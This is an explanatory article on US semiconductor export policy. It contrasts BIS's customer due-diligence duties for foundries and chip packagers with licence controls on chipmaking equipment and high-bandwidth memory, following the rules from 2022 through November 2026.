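# Customer checks by chip packagers versus controls on chipmaking equipment and materials in semiconductor export policy

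## What are the two kinds of rule, and why does chip packaging matter to both?

Semiconductor export controls are legal limits on selling foreign buyers chips or the machines, materials, software and know-how for making them. Since October 2022 the United States has used these limits to keep China from obtaining the processors used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls.

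BIS relies on two kinds of rule. A transaction-level check obliges a seller or service provider to examine each customer, order and destination before shipping. A capability control requires a licence for an item, such as a lithography machine or a type of memory, because of what it is or can produce. Chip packaging, the step that turns bare pieces of silicon into a working processor, comes under both. Packagers handle the processor late enough in production to see what it has become, so packaging is a useful place for a check. Packagers of AI processors also depend on memory that is subject to BIS capability controls.

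### From design to finished processor

NVIDIA, the leading seller of AI processors, designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. NVIDIA's *Business*, the opening part of its February 2026 annual report, lists their roles. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung produce the wafers as foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. NVIDIA uses a packaging process called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, package and test the final products.

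A foundry starts with the designer's file and a wafer, a blank disc of silicon. It builds the circuits in layers by photolithography (projecting a pattern with light), deposition (adding thin films) and etching (cutting material away). *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says BIS defines a "front-end fabricator" by these steps. Each wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. Technicians probe the wafer to find faulty copies before a saw cuts it into individual bare chips, called dies.

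The packager then places one or more logic dies next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies that feed the processor data quickly. Both sit on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with dense wiring, and the interposer sits on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. More tests follow, such as burn-in, in which the packager runs the part at high temperature and voltage to expose early failures. Sometimes the foundry does all of this itself, as TSMC does with CoWoS. Otherwise, an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) does it.

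The company holding a chip during production may not own it. The contract between designer and foundry determines when ownership of the finished wafers transfers. According to the 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of Amkor Technology, the largest OSAT with headquarters in the United States, customers generally consign their wafers to Amkor and keep both title and the risk of loss. The customer may be the designer, or a foundry that manages the whole job and subcontracts the packaging. NVIDIA sometimes buys memory and substrates directly, so those parts can also belong to the designer before packaging begins. Amkor also offers drop shipment, sending finished chips directly to wherever the customer specifies. An OSAT can therefore export an advanced processor that it never owned to a recipient with whom it has no contract.

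### How packaging came to decide performance

Ten years ago, few people in Washington thought of chip packaging as strategic. In April 2016, the US chip designer AMD sold 85 percent of its only two packaging plants to affiliates of the Chinese packager Tongfu Microelectronics for about $371 million (Wilcox, 2026, *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*). A Chinese state fund supplied roughly three quarters of the money. The US committee that screens foreign investment did not review the sale, which was seen as a routine restructuring.

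Two engineering limits have since made packaging more important. The first is that ordinary memory, centimetres away on a circuit board, can't supply data as fast as an AI processor can use it. HBM on an interposer sits millimetres away and has far more connections, so less of the processor stands idle. The second limit is die size. A lithography machine can expose only a small area at a time, and large dies are more likely to contain a defect. Designers who want more transistors than one die can hold therefore split the processor into several dies and use advanced packaging, which joins them so closely that they work as one processor. AMD's MI300X, an AI processor that TSMC packages, combines dies and memory in this way.

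Amkor's accounts reflect the shift. Its more advanced product lines rose from 77.4 percent of sales in 2023 to 82.8 percent in 2025, although phones and tablets are still its biggest market. Wilcox cites a securities-industry report from March 2026 that described packaging capacity as a bigger constraint than wafer fabrication on deploying AI chips in China. This was an analyst's judgement, not a count of factory output.

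Nobody can tell whether a processor exceeds an export limit by looking at its dies separately. Two dies with 20 billion transistors each make a 40-billion-transistor processor when they are packaged together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the problem in its rule of 16 January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. A customer could order a die just small enough to avoid a foundry's suspicion, then hire an outside packaging company (an OSAT) to build it into a package above the legal limit. Doing the packaging in-house does not fully solve this for a foundry, because its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's confidential design file, and performance is hard to determine from a design file anyway.

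### The legal vocabulary

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications. Lawyers from Covington & Burling explained the basics in a June 2026 webinar for the ESD Alliance (2026), a trade group for makers of chip-design software. Sensitive items have an Export Control Classification Number, and other items within the EAR are classified as EAR99. The most capable AI chips are classified as 3A090.a, which BIS defines by performance thresholds, chiefly "total processing performance" (how much arithmetic a chip can do per second, adjusted for the precision of the numbers) and "performance density" (that figure relative to the chip's area).

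The code, destination, recipient and intended use together determine whether a shipper needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for the shipment. The requirement can apply to an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer, which is a change of user or use within one foreign country. BIS grants some licences, so a requirement is not always a ban. In August 2025, NVIDIA obtained licences to ship its H20 processor to certain Chinese customers, and it took in about $60 million under them.

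US law applies to a packager in Taiwan or Malaysia mainly through the foreign direct product rule. This rule brings a foreign-made item under the EAR if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant or equipment that is itself such a product. The rule applies only to particular destinations, users or uses, but it covers nearly all advanced chips because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notes, making them requires US technology, software and tools. Customer checks at foreign packagers and controls on equipment therefore both depend on US strength in chipmaking tools. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole system will cover less if the US technological lead erodes.

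BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:1 contains countries of national-security concern, D:4 those of missile-technology concern, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. The groups overlap, and BIS rules usually name Macau alongside D:5. For AI chips, BIS has exempted countries in these groups from the licence requirement if they also belong to the friendlier groups A:5 or A:6. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists the rest, including Afghanistan, Armenia and Azerbaijan. NVIDIA gives Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as examples of countries the requirement covers, and Israel as an example of one it does not.

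The licence requirement for advanced chips also applies to buyers headquartered in D:5 or Macau even when they operate elsewhere, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe needs the same licence as its parent. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, after the abandonment of another rule had left some doubt, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

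Some restrictions apply to named organisations. Exports to organisations on the Entity List need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries to the list, 13 entities in all. Foundries then needed a licence to send chips to them or to anyone acting on their behalf, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

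Other duties depend on what the shipper knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from wilful avoidance of the facts, so a company gains no protection by declining to ask. A red flag is a circumstance that requires a company to inquire about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers do not resolve the red flag, the company should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. In October 2023, BIS gave foundries Red Flag 19, which concerned any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the 3A090 threshold, and the flag gave foundries no guidance on those chips.

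### One processor, two ways to stop it

TSMC has already made dies that reached the Chinese company Huawei through an intermediary. Suppose another Chinese company wants an AI processor that it cannot legally buy. It sets up a design firm in a third country, conceals its ownership, and orders the dies from a foundry in Taiwan. The foundry ships the wafers to an OSAT, which asks who the designer is and how many transistors the finished package will contain, but gets no reliable answer. Under the due-diligence rule, BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a chip until one of a few accepted sources shows otherwise, so the OSAT must obtain a licence or keep the processor where it is. This is a transaction-level check, which the foundry or packager shipping the chip must make for each shipment, usually after the dies have been made. CSIS argues that foundries bear the greatest burden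 in practice because they must collect information from designers and packagers and report it to BIS.

If the company takes the same design to a foundry in China, no packager in Taiwan or Malaysia sees it. But the Chinese foundry needs machines that can print and etch features that small, and a foreign toolmaker cannot ship them without a licence. Even if the foundry manages with older machines, the local packager still needs HBM, which a foreign memory maker needs a licence to supply. These licence requirements are capability controls. They bind whoever exports the machine, material or memory, and they apply because of the item's own classification (3B001 for much of the chipmaking equipment, 3A090.c for HBM). They can take effect years before anyone designs the processor they prevent.

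The timing affects how much harm a mistake can do. An OSAT that believes a customer's false answer lets one order through and can refuse the next, whereas a machine that reaches a fab can keep producing wafers for years, for customers the toolmaker never deals with.

### Where the two kinds overlap

The two kinds of rule overlap. The due-diligence rule is about customers, but it starts with engineering facts: whether the foundry made the die at the 16/14-nanometre generation or a later one, how many transistors the package holds, and whether it contains HBM. BIS chose such markers because customers can lie about performance, whereas a foundry knows its own manufacturing process and can confirm the transistor count with the packager. HBM appears in both kinds of rule, as a warning sign in customer checks and as a controlled product.

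Many equipment controls also depend on who the buyer is. In December 2024 BIS gave 16 organisations on the Entity List a "footnote 5" designation for supporting, or being able to support, China's production of advanced chips, and it extended US control over foreign-made equipment bound for them. The January 2025 due-diligence rule widened that reach to any facility of concern that produces advanced logic or memory chips, listed or not, if the seller has "knowledge" of where the item is going. Similar rules cover chip-design and manufacturing software. The Covington lawyers told the ESD Alliance that a seller can need a licence to supply software for production at a Chinese chip plant even when it does not know whether the plant makes advanced chips. Toolmakers and software firms must therefore investigate their customers much as packagers do, and dishonest customers can deceive them in similar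 ways.

### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS has issued rules of both kinds, often in the same package.

- October 2022: BIS required licences to send China chips above set performance thresholds and certain chipmaking equipment, and restricted the help that US persons could give to some Chinese fabs.
- October 2023: One rule tightened the chip thresholds, extended the licence requirement to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and gave foundries new red flags. A companion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the equipment controls.
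- September 2024: BIS and allied governments added controls on advanced chipmaking equipment and on technology for gate-all-around transistors, a newer transistor design.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted more equipment and, for the first time, HBM as such. A parallel rule put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, by the count in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.
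- 15 January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. BIS told its officers that May not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.
- 16 January 2025: The due-diligence rule introduced the presumption about advanced logic chips and the lists of approved designers and packagers.
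- September 2025: The Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to companies in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025). BIS suspended it that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
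- January 2026: BIS set conditions for licensing some AI chips to China, including a cap on shipments of each product at 50 percent of the volume sold for use in the United States, in a rule in the Federal Register (2026).
- April 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave chip designers until 31 December 2026, instead of 13 April, to apply for approved status.
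- 19 November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It also left foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised. Which ways remain depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

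## What must foundries and packaging companies check before they ship?

Before a foundry or packager ships an advanced logic chip, it must find out who designed the chip, who will package it and roughly how many transistors the finished package will hold. BIS created these duties in the due-diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025, and gave companies until 31 January to comply. A company with one of three accepted kinds of evidence can ship the chip as an ordinary product. Without that evidence, it must treat the chip as a 3A090.a processor and meet the licence requirements for that category.

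The core of the rule is a note to the 3A090.a entry in the EAR's list of controlled items. BIS supplemented the note with definitions, two lists of trusted companies, a questionnaire about customers and a schedule of reports.

### From a warning sign to a presumption

For packages with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, Red Flag 19 only required a foundry to ask more questions, and the customer usually answered them. A customer buying for a banned company has a reason to lie. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called this risk "not hypothetical" because it had observed persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had reached Huawei. Also in January 2025, BIS added 16 organisations to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

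BIS therefore based the new rule on the manufacturing process and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packager can verify themselves. Neither measures performance directly, but BIS reasoned that a package with few enough transistors is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. A high count is weaker evidence that a package is one, because large processors for laptops or network equipment can also hold tens of billions of transistors. For those products, BIS accepts performance figures from designers it trusts.

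The presumption also moved the burden of proof. Under Red Flag 19, a foundry could ship a chip unless something looked suspicious, but now it has to treat an advanced logic chip as restricted until it has evidence that it isn't.

### How BIS measures a chip's performance

A chip falls under 3A090.a if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP with this formula:

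TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic arithmetic of a neural network. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, the company adds their scores.

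NVIDIA's A100, an AI processor from 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the threshold. Multiplying the datasheet speed by the bit length is quicker and gives the same answer (312 × 16 = 4,992).

Including the bit length makes scores comparable across levels of precision. A chip that runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit operations gets the same TPP for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Some chips run faster on "sparse" data by skipping multiplications by zero, but BIS uses the speed for dense data.

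A chip below the main TPP threshold can still fall under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and 400 square millimetres of such dies has a density of 6.0, so it is restricted even though its TPP is half the main threshold. A separate entry, 3A090.b, covers some less powerful or less dense chips. The presumption does not apply to that entry, so a chip outside 3A090.a may still need a licence under 3A090.b.

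BIS also presumes that the chip's designer intended or marketed it for data centres. A chip for other uses falls outside 3A090.a if its TPP is below 4,800. If its TPP is higher, it may qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission to ship without applying for a licence. Unless a foundry overcomes the presumption, it cannot rely on either rule by describing the chip as a gaming product.

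### Which chips the presumption covers, and how to count their transistors

The presumption applies to logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors at any node. Node names are partly marketing labels, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ties "16/14 nanometre" to a chart in the 2016 edition of an industry roadmap. Only foundries and packagers have to make the presumption, so a distributor that resells a finished chip classifies it in the ordinary way. BIS also excluded items classified as certain kinds of computer. BIS explained that, in practice, the presumption mainly arises when a foundry wants to send a chip to its designer or to an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT).

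The relevant number is the "aggregated approximated transistor count", the total for all the advanced logic dies in the final package. It excludes HBM and logic dies made on older processes with flat transistors.

A foundry or packager can estimate a die's transistor count in two ways. The simpler way is to multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into one square millimetre. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors. This method requires no access to the customer's confidential design, which some contracts forbid a foundry to analyse. It may greatly overstate the true count, because designers rarely fill a die so densely, but a company can rely on any result below the limit. For close cases, the company can run standard verification software on the layout file to estimate the transistors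 actually present.

### Three ways to overcome the presumption

If a chip's designer is approved or authorised, the foundry or packager can rely on the designer's datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density as evidence that the chip is outside 3A090.a. The transistor count then doesn't matter, and the note sets no condition on who packages the chip. An approved designer can therefore have a very large chip made, as long as the chip's performance stays below the thresholds.

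If the foundry packages the die itself, at a site outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it can overcome the presumption by attesting that the transistor count is below a limit. BIS accepts the foundry's attestation because the foundry built the package and knows what it contains.

**Packaging by an approved OSAT.** If an OSAT on BIS's list packages the chip, its attestation has the same effect, with the same limits. Eligibility depends on the company, and the note sets no condition on where its plant is. The foundry ships the dies to the OSAT before the package exists, so it has to rely on what the OSAT reports about the planned product.

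For packages with HBM the limit is always 30 billion transistors. For packages without it, the Bureau of Industry and Security set limits that rise over time:

| Year in which the shipment is completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion, read literally |
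| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The entry for 2028 reflects a gap in the note, which gives the 35-billion limit for shipments "completed in 2027" and the 40-billion limit for shipments "completed in 2029 or thereafter". BIS probably meant the 35-billion limit to cover both 2027 and 2028, but a cautious foundry would return to the 30-billion limit in 2028. Until 2027, leaving out HBM does not raise a customer's limit, and a package below 30 billion passes even if it contains HBM.

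Another paragraph of the note appears to tell companies to presume that chips *below* the limits are restricted, which would defeat both packaging routes. BIS's explanation, published with the rule, makes clear that the agency meant chips *exceeding* the limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made a more serious error in January 2025, when it revised the table of licence requirements. The revised table applied the worldwide requirement to the entire 3A090 entry "except 3A090.a", the chips the rule was meant to control. The Bureau changed this to "applies to 3A090.a" in a correction effective on 11 February 2025. It reprinted the note in the same document but left the transistor limits unchanged, including the gap in 2028 and the garbled paragraph.

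None of the three routes helps when the chip really is a 3A090.a processor, as NVIDIA's leading products are. Foundries can ship many of those chips to packagers under License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing. It covers shipments to private companies for development, production or storage, provided that neither the recipient, its headquarters nor its ultimate parent's headquarters is in Macau or a D:5 country. In the due-diligence rule, BIS restricted this exception, for 3A090.a chips, to those from approved or authorised designers, so a designer's status affects the production of restricted chips as well as the treatment of unrestricted ones.

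### How companies qualify

BIS began with 33 approved designers and 24 approved OSATs. The designers include NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek, as well as companies better known for other products, such as Boeing and Tesla. The OSATs include specialist packagers such as Amkor and ASE, and foundries that do packaging, such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel and UMC.

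To draw up the OSAT list, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looked for packagers that already handled advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS and other agencies then vetted each one using public and government information. Packagers can apply to BIS to join the list, and a committee of several US agencies, the End-User Review Committee, decides. An applicant must have assembled, tested or packaged chips before, or have credible plans to do so.

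An applicant is ineligible if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS feared that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. This applies wherever the plant is, so a Malaysian packager with a Chinese ultimate parent is ineligible. The two packaging plants that AMD sold to affiliates of Tongfu in 2016 are ineligible for this reason. A minority Chinese shareholding does not by itself disqualify an applicant, but the applicant must describe its ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures and ties to any government or military.

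The committee considers several other factors:

- the applicant's record of appropriate end uses and its compliance with US export controls
- its ability to prevent misuse and diversion
- its relationships with US and foreign companies
- the need for a site visit before approval
- the export controls of the country where it has its headquarters

The applicant must list the advanced logic chips it expects to handle, with their technical details, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. It must also report any material change in its circumstances. The committee can suspend or revoke approval. A refusal creates no new licence requirement, and the company may apply again.

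Approved designers go through a similar process. Authorised designers get a more temporary status without waiting for the committee's decision. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and members of multilateral export-control arrangements. It must not be located in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. It must also supply the foundry with information for BIS. Companies from Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, according to BIS, so most orders could continue without a licence. BIS expected the rule to lead to only 375 extra licence applications a year.

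The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended authorised status to become a temporary step towards full approval. Under the regulation, a designer would qualify by meeting the criteria until 13 April 2026 (some summaries say April 2025). After that, it would also need to have applied for approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied. Six days before the deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. It estimated that the extension would add 20 approved designers.

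In its summary of the extension, BIS wrote that applicants may count as authorised for 180 days after the December deadline, but under the amended regulation the 180 days run from the date of each application. Taken literally, the regulation penalises companies that applied early. A designer that applied on 31 December 2026 would keep its status until 29 June 2027, but one that applied on 1 June 2026 would have used up its 180 days before the deadline.

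### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

The foundry must complete a "Know Your Customer" form with 21 yes-or-no questions for each authorised designer. "Yes" is the worrying answer to every question. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag, which it must investigate further before going ahead.

The form starts with questions about whether the designer is a real business, including whether it lacks a website, whether its phone number has a country code that doesn't match its address, and whether public records show only a handful of employees at a supposedly large company. The foundry then checks the designer's name, address and senior staff against the US government's Consolidated Screening List of restricted parties, and checks whether any company in the designer's corporate hierarchy is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The remaining questions are about the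 order, such as whether the quantity is too large for the customer, the final destination is a freight forwarder, or the customer is paying more than the market price.

These questions can expose a hastily assembled shell company, but a better-prepared one could have a working website, a matching phone number and a plausible order. A shell company would find it harder to pass the ownership questions honestly, but the foundry has to find the owners to answer them.

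The foundry sends the form to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter, with the designer's contact details and the names and quantities of the 3A090.a or presumed 3A090.a chips it sold to the designer. The first report was due by 31 May 2025, and reports about a designer stop once BIS approves that designer. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because few companies can make such chips, while many more design or package them.

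The form and the reports applied only to authorised designers, who by definition came from places that BIS considered lower-risk. Designers in Singapore or China could not be authorised. If a foundry or approved OSAT attested that such a designer's chip was below the transistor limit, the foundry could ship the chip without reporting the designer. The foundry still had a general duty to investigate red flags, but BIS received less routine information about these designers than about those in Taiwan or Germany.

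### Two orders under the 2025 text

Suppose a designer in Singapore, which is not on BIS's list of approved designers, asks a Taiwanese foundry to make chips with 25 billion transistors each on a 7-nanometre process, for delivery to Singapore. The presumption applies because of the 7-nanometre process. The designer cannot overcome it with its datasheet because it is neither approved nor authorised. The designer cannot be authorised because Singapore is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5.

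If the foundry packages the chip in Taiwan and attests that it has 25 billion transistors, the chip is below the 30-billion limit and is no longer presumed to be a 3A090.a processor. An attestation from an approved OSAT such as ASE would have the same effect. If the designer insists on an unlisted packager, the foundry has no accepted evidence of the count, so the chip is still presumed to be a 3A090.a processor.

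The designer then orders a die with 20 billion transistors and plans to put two of them in each package. Each die would pass alone, but the package has 40 billion transistors and exceeds the limit for 2025 and 2026. Leaving out HBM does not help in later years, because the limit in 2027 is 35 billion and from 2029 the count must be *below* 40 billion. Neither the foundry nor an approved OSAT could truthfully give the required attestation, so the order would need a licence.

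In the first order, the attestation removes the presumption, but the 25-billion-transistor chip would still meet the definition of 3A090.a if it had a TPP of 4,992, and a foundry that knew this could not lawfully ignore it. The transistor limit gives the foundry a workable test, and BIS accepts some risk that an unusually efficient chip will meet the definition with fewer transistors.

### Was the rule still in force after May 2025?

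BIS published the due-diligence rule one day after the AI Diffusion Rule, and the rules depended on each other. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes them as jointly establishing a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips and related items. BIS set out the requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, along with a tiered system of permissions and new controls on the weights of some AI models. It used the due-diligence rule to tell foundries and packagers which chips to presume were covered.

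In May 2025, after protests from industry and US partners, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a replacement. The rule remained in the regulations. A foundry that could not overcome the presumption had to follow all the licence requirements for 3A090.a chips, but it was no longer clear whether these included the worldwide licence requirement.

The February 2025 correction supported the stricter reading. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that chips under the presumption had needed a licence worldwide since 31 January, while other 3A090.a chips needed one only for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. But the worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has decided not to enforce. Morrison Foerster describes wider uncertainty in this period about parts of that rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into law. On 31 May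 2026, BIS clarified one such point in guidance on the foreign operations of companies from D:5 countries and Macau.

In an August 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called for the government to enforce the due-diligence rule so that "chipmakers conduct adequate due diligence on their customers", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

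The regulations gave his position a good legal basis. BIS had issued the due-diligence rule separately from the AI Diffusion Rule, with its own compliance date, so the May 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not repeal the due-diligence rule. Under the Trump administration, BIS also corrected the due-diligence rule in February 2025 and extended its deadline for designers in April 2026. It would have had little reason to extend the deadline if it considered the rule no longer in force. His position was weaker on the rule's reach, because a foundry could accept that the presumption was binding and still doubt that a presumed chip needed a licence for, say, Japan.

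### What changed on 19 November 2026

BIS resolved much of this doubt with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule formally rescinds the worldwide licence requirement and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept the manufacturing exception that lets foundries send restricted chips to packagers. It also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which keeps foreign-made AI chips under US jurisdiction wherever companies send them. Whether a shipment needs a licence now depends on its destination, the headquarters of the companies involved and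 the intended use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption but narrowed the ways to overcome it. Designers that are neither approved nor authorised can no longer use the two packaging routes if they are based, or their ultimate parent is headquartered, in a place where AI chips need a licence. These places are country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A low transistor count is no longer enough for these designers, even when TSMC or an approved OSAT vouches for it. BIS explained that the change gives the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production in third countries. Under the 2025 text, those companies' orders could go ahead without the government's approval.

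The Singapore designer's package with 40 billion transistors still fails. Its chip with 25 billion transistors now fails too, because the foundry can no longer use its own count or an OSAT's to overcome the presumption. Exporting 3A090.a chips to Singapore now requires a licence, so the foundry needs one to deliver either product there. The designer can apply to become an approved designer, because the bar on applicants covers only Macau and the D:5 countries. If BIS approves it, its datasheet will be enough to clear any chip below the performance thresholds.

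A Chinese designer cannot join the approved list or become authorised, so it has to obtain a licence or use an older process with flat transistors, above the 16/14-nanometre node. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC responded within days and will halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers get US licences. Chinese designers will mostly have to use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. The report relies on unnamed sources; TSMC said only that it was aware of the rules and would comply where they applied.

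The amendment also affects companies with no Chinese connection. Brazil and Malaysia now face the licence requirement, although BIS's original OSAT list included HT Micron of Brazil and KESM of Malaysia. The packaging routes now depend on where the designer comes from as well as the packager's reliability. In the Korean trade press, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described the approved-OSAT route as a "fast track" for orders from designers in third countries. It linked the change to Chinese companies' use of shell companies in such countries, and reported concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers.

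The November rule gives foundries another reason to investigate customers. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 2,400 A100 processors) to Chinese companies or others headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). To comply with the new control, BIS expects foreign foundries, chip exporters and data centres to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This goes further than the parent-company test for OSATs, which covers only the headquarters of the applicant and its ultimate parent.

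In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule on 16 November as "an important step". The committee presented it mainly as a measure against remote access to AI chips. The more immediate change for foundries and packagers is that they must now establish where a designer and its ultimate parent are based before they can use a transistor count.

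## What do the controls on equipment, materials and memory restrict?

The due-diligence rule does not reach a chip made and packaged entirely in China, so BIS relies on capability controls there. These controls are tightest on the machines that print and etch circuits, and they cover only some packaging equipment. For example, exporting a machine that etches deep holes through a memory die can require a licence for any buyer in China, while exporting one that bonds the dies together often does not.

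### How BIS writes a capability control

Most of these controls combine a technical parameter, a list of destinations and a clause about end use. One entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule covers machines for epitaxy, the growth of a crystalline layer on a wafer. A machine meets the parameter if it has a chamber for cleaning the wafer before growth and a growth chamber designed to run at 685 °C or below. An exporter needs a licence to send such a machine to Macau or a D:5 country, whoever the buyer is.

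The entry does not cover a machine without the cleaning chamber, but the exporter may still need a licence under the end-use clause, which applies when the exporter knows what the buyer will do with the item. If the buyer is a Chinese plant that will use the item to make advanced chips, the exporter needs a licence for anything under US jurisdiction, including solvents and spare screws.

The choice of parameter matters because a toolmaker can redesign a machine to fall outside the control. The epitaxy entry used to specify the atmosphere inside the chamber, but BIS removed that condition in December 2024 so that the entry would cover every machine with similar performance, whatever its design. For a similar reason, it also removed the condition that certain deposition machines keep wafers in a high vacuum between steps.

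### The machines that make wafers

The December 2024 rule introduced controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS sorted the machines by how closely they are tied to advanced chips. Machines used only for advanced production, or designed for it, are in 3B001 and need a licence for any buyer in Macau or a D:5 country. Machines that also have legitimate uses in making older chips are in two new entries, 3B993 and 3B994. BIS decided against a nationwide licence requirement for these, so whether they need a licence depends largely on the buyer.

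BIS moved seven kinds of machine from 3B001 to 3B993. This part of the rule relaxed controls for Chinese plants that make only older chips.

Lithography shows how the sorting works. BIS first calculates the smallest feature that a machine can print:

Minimum resolvable feature size = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

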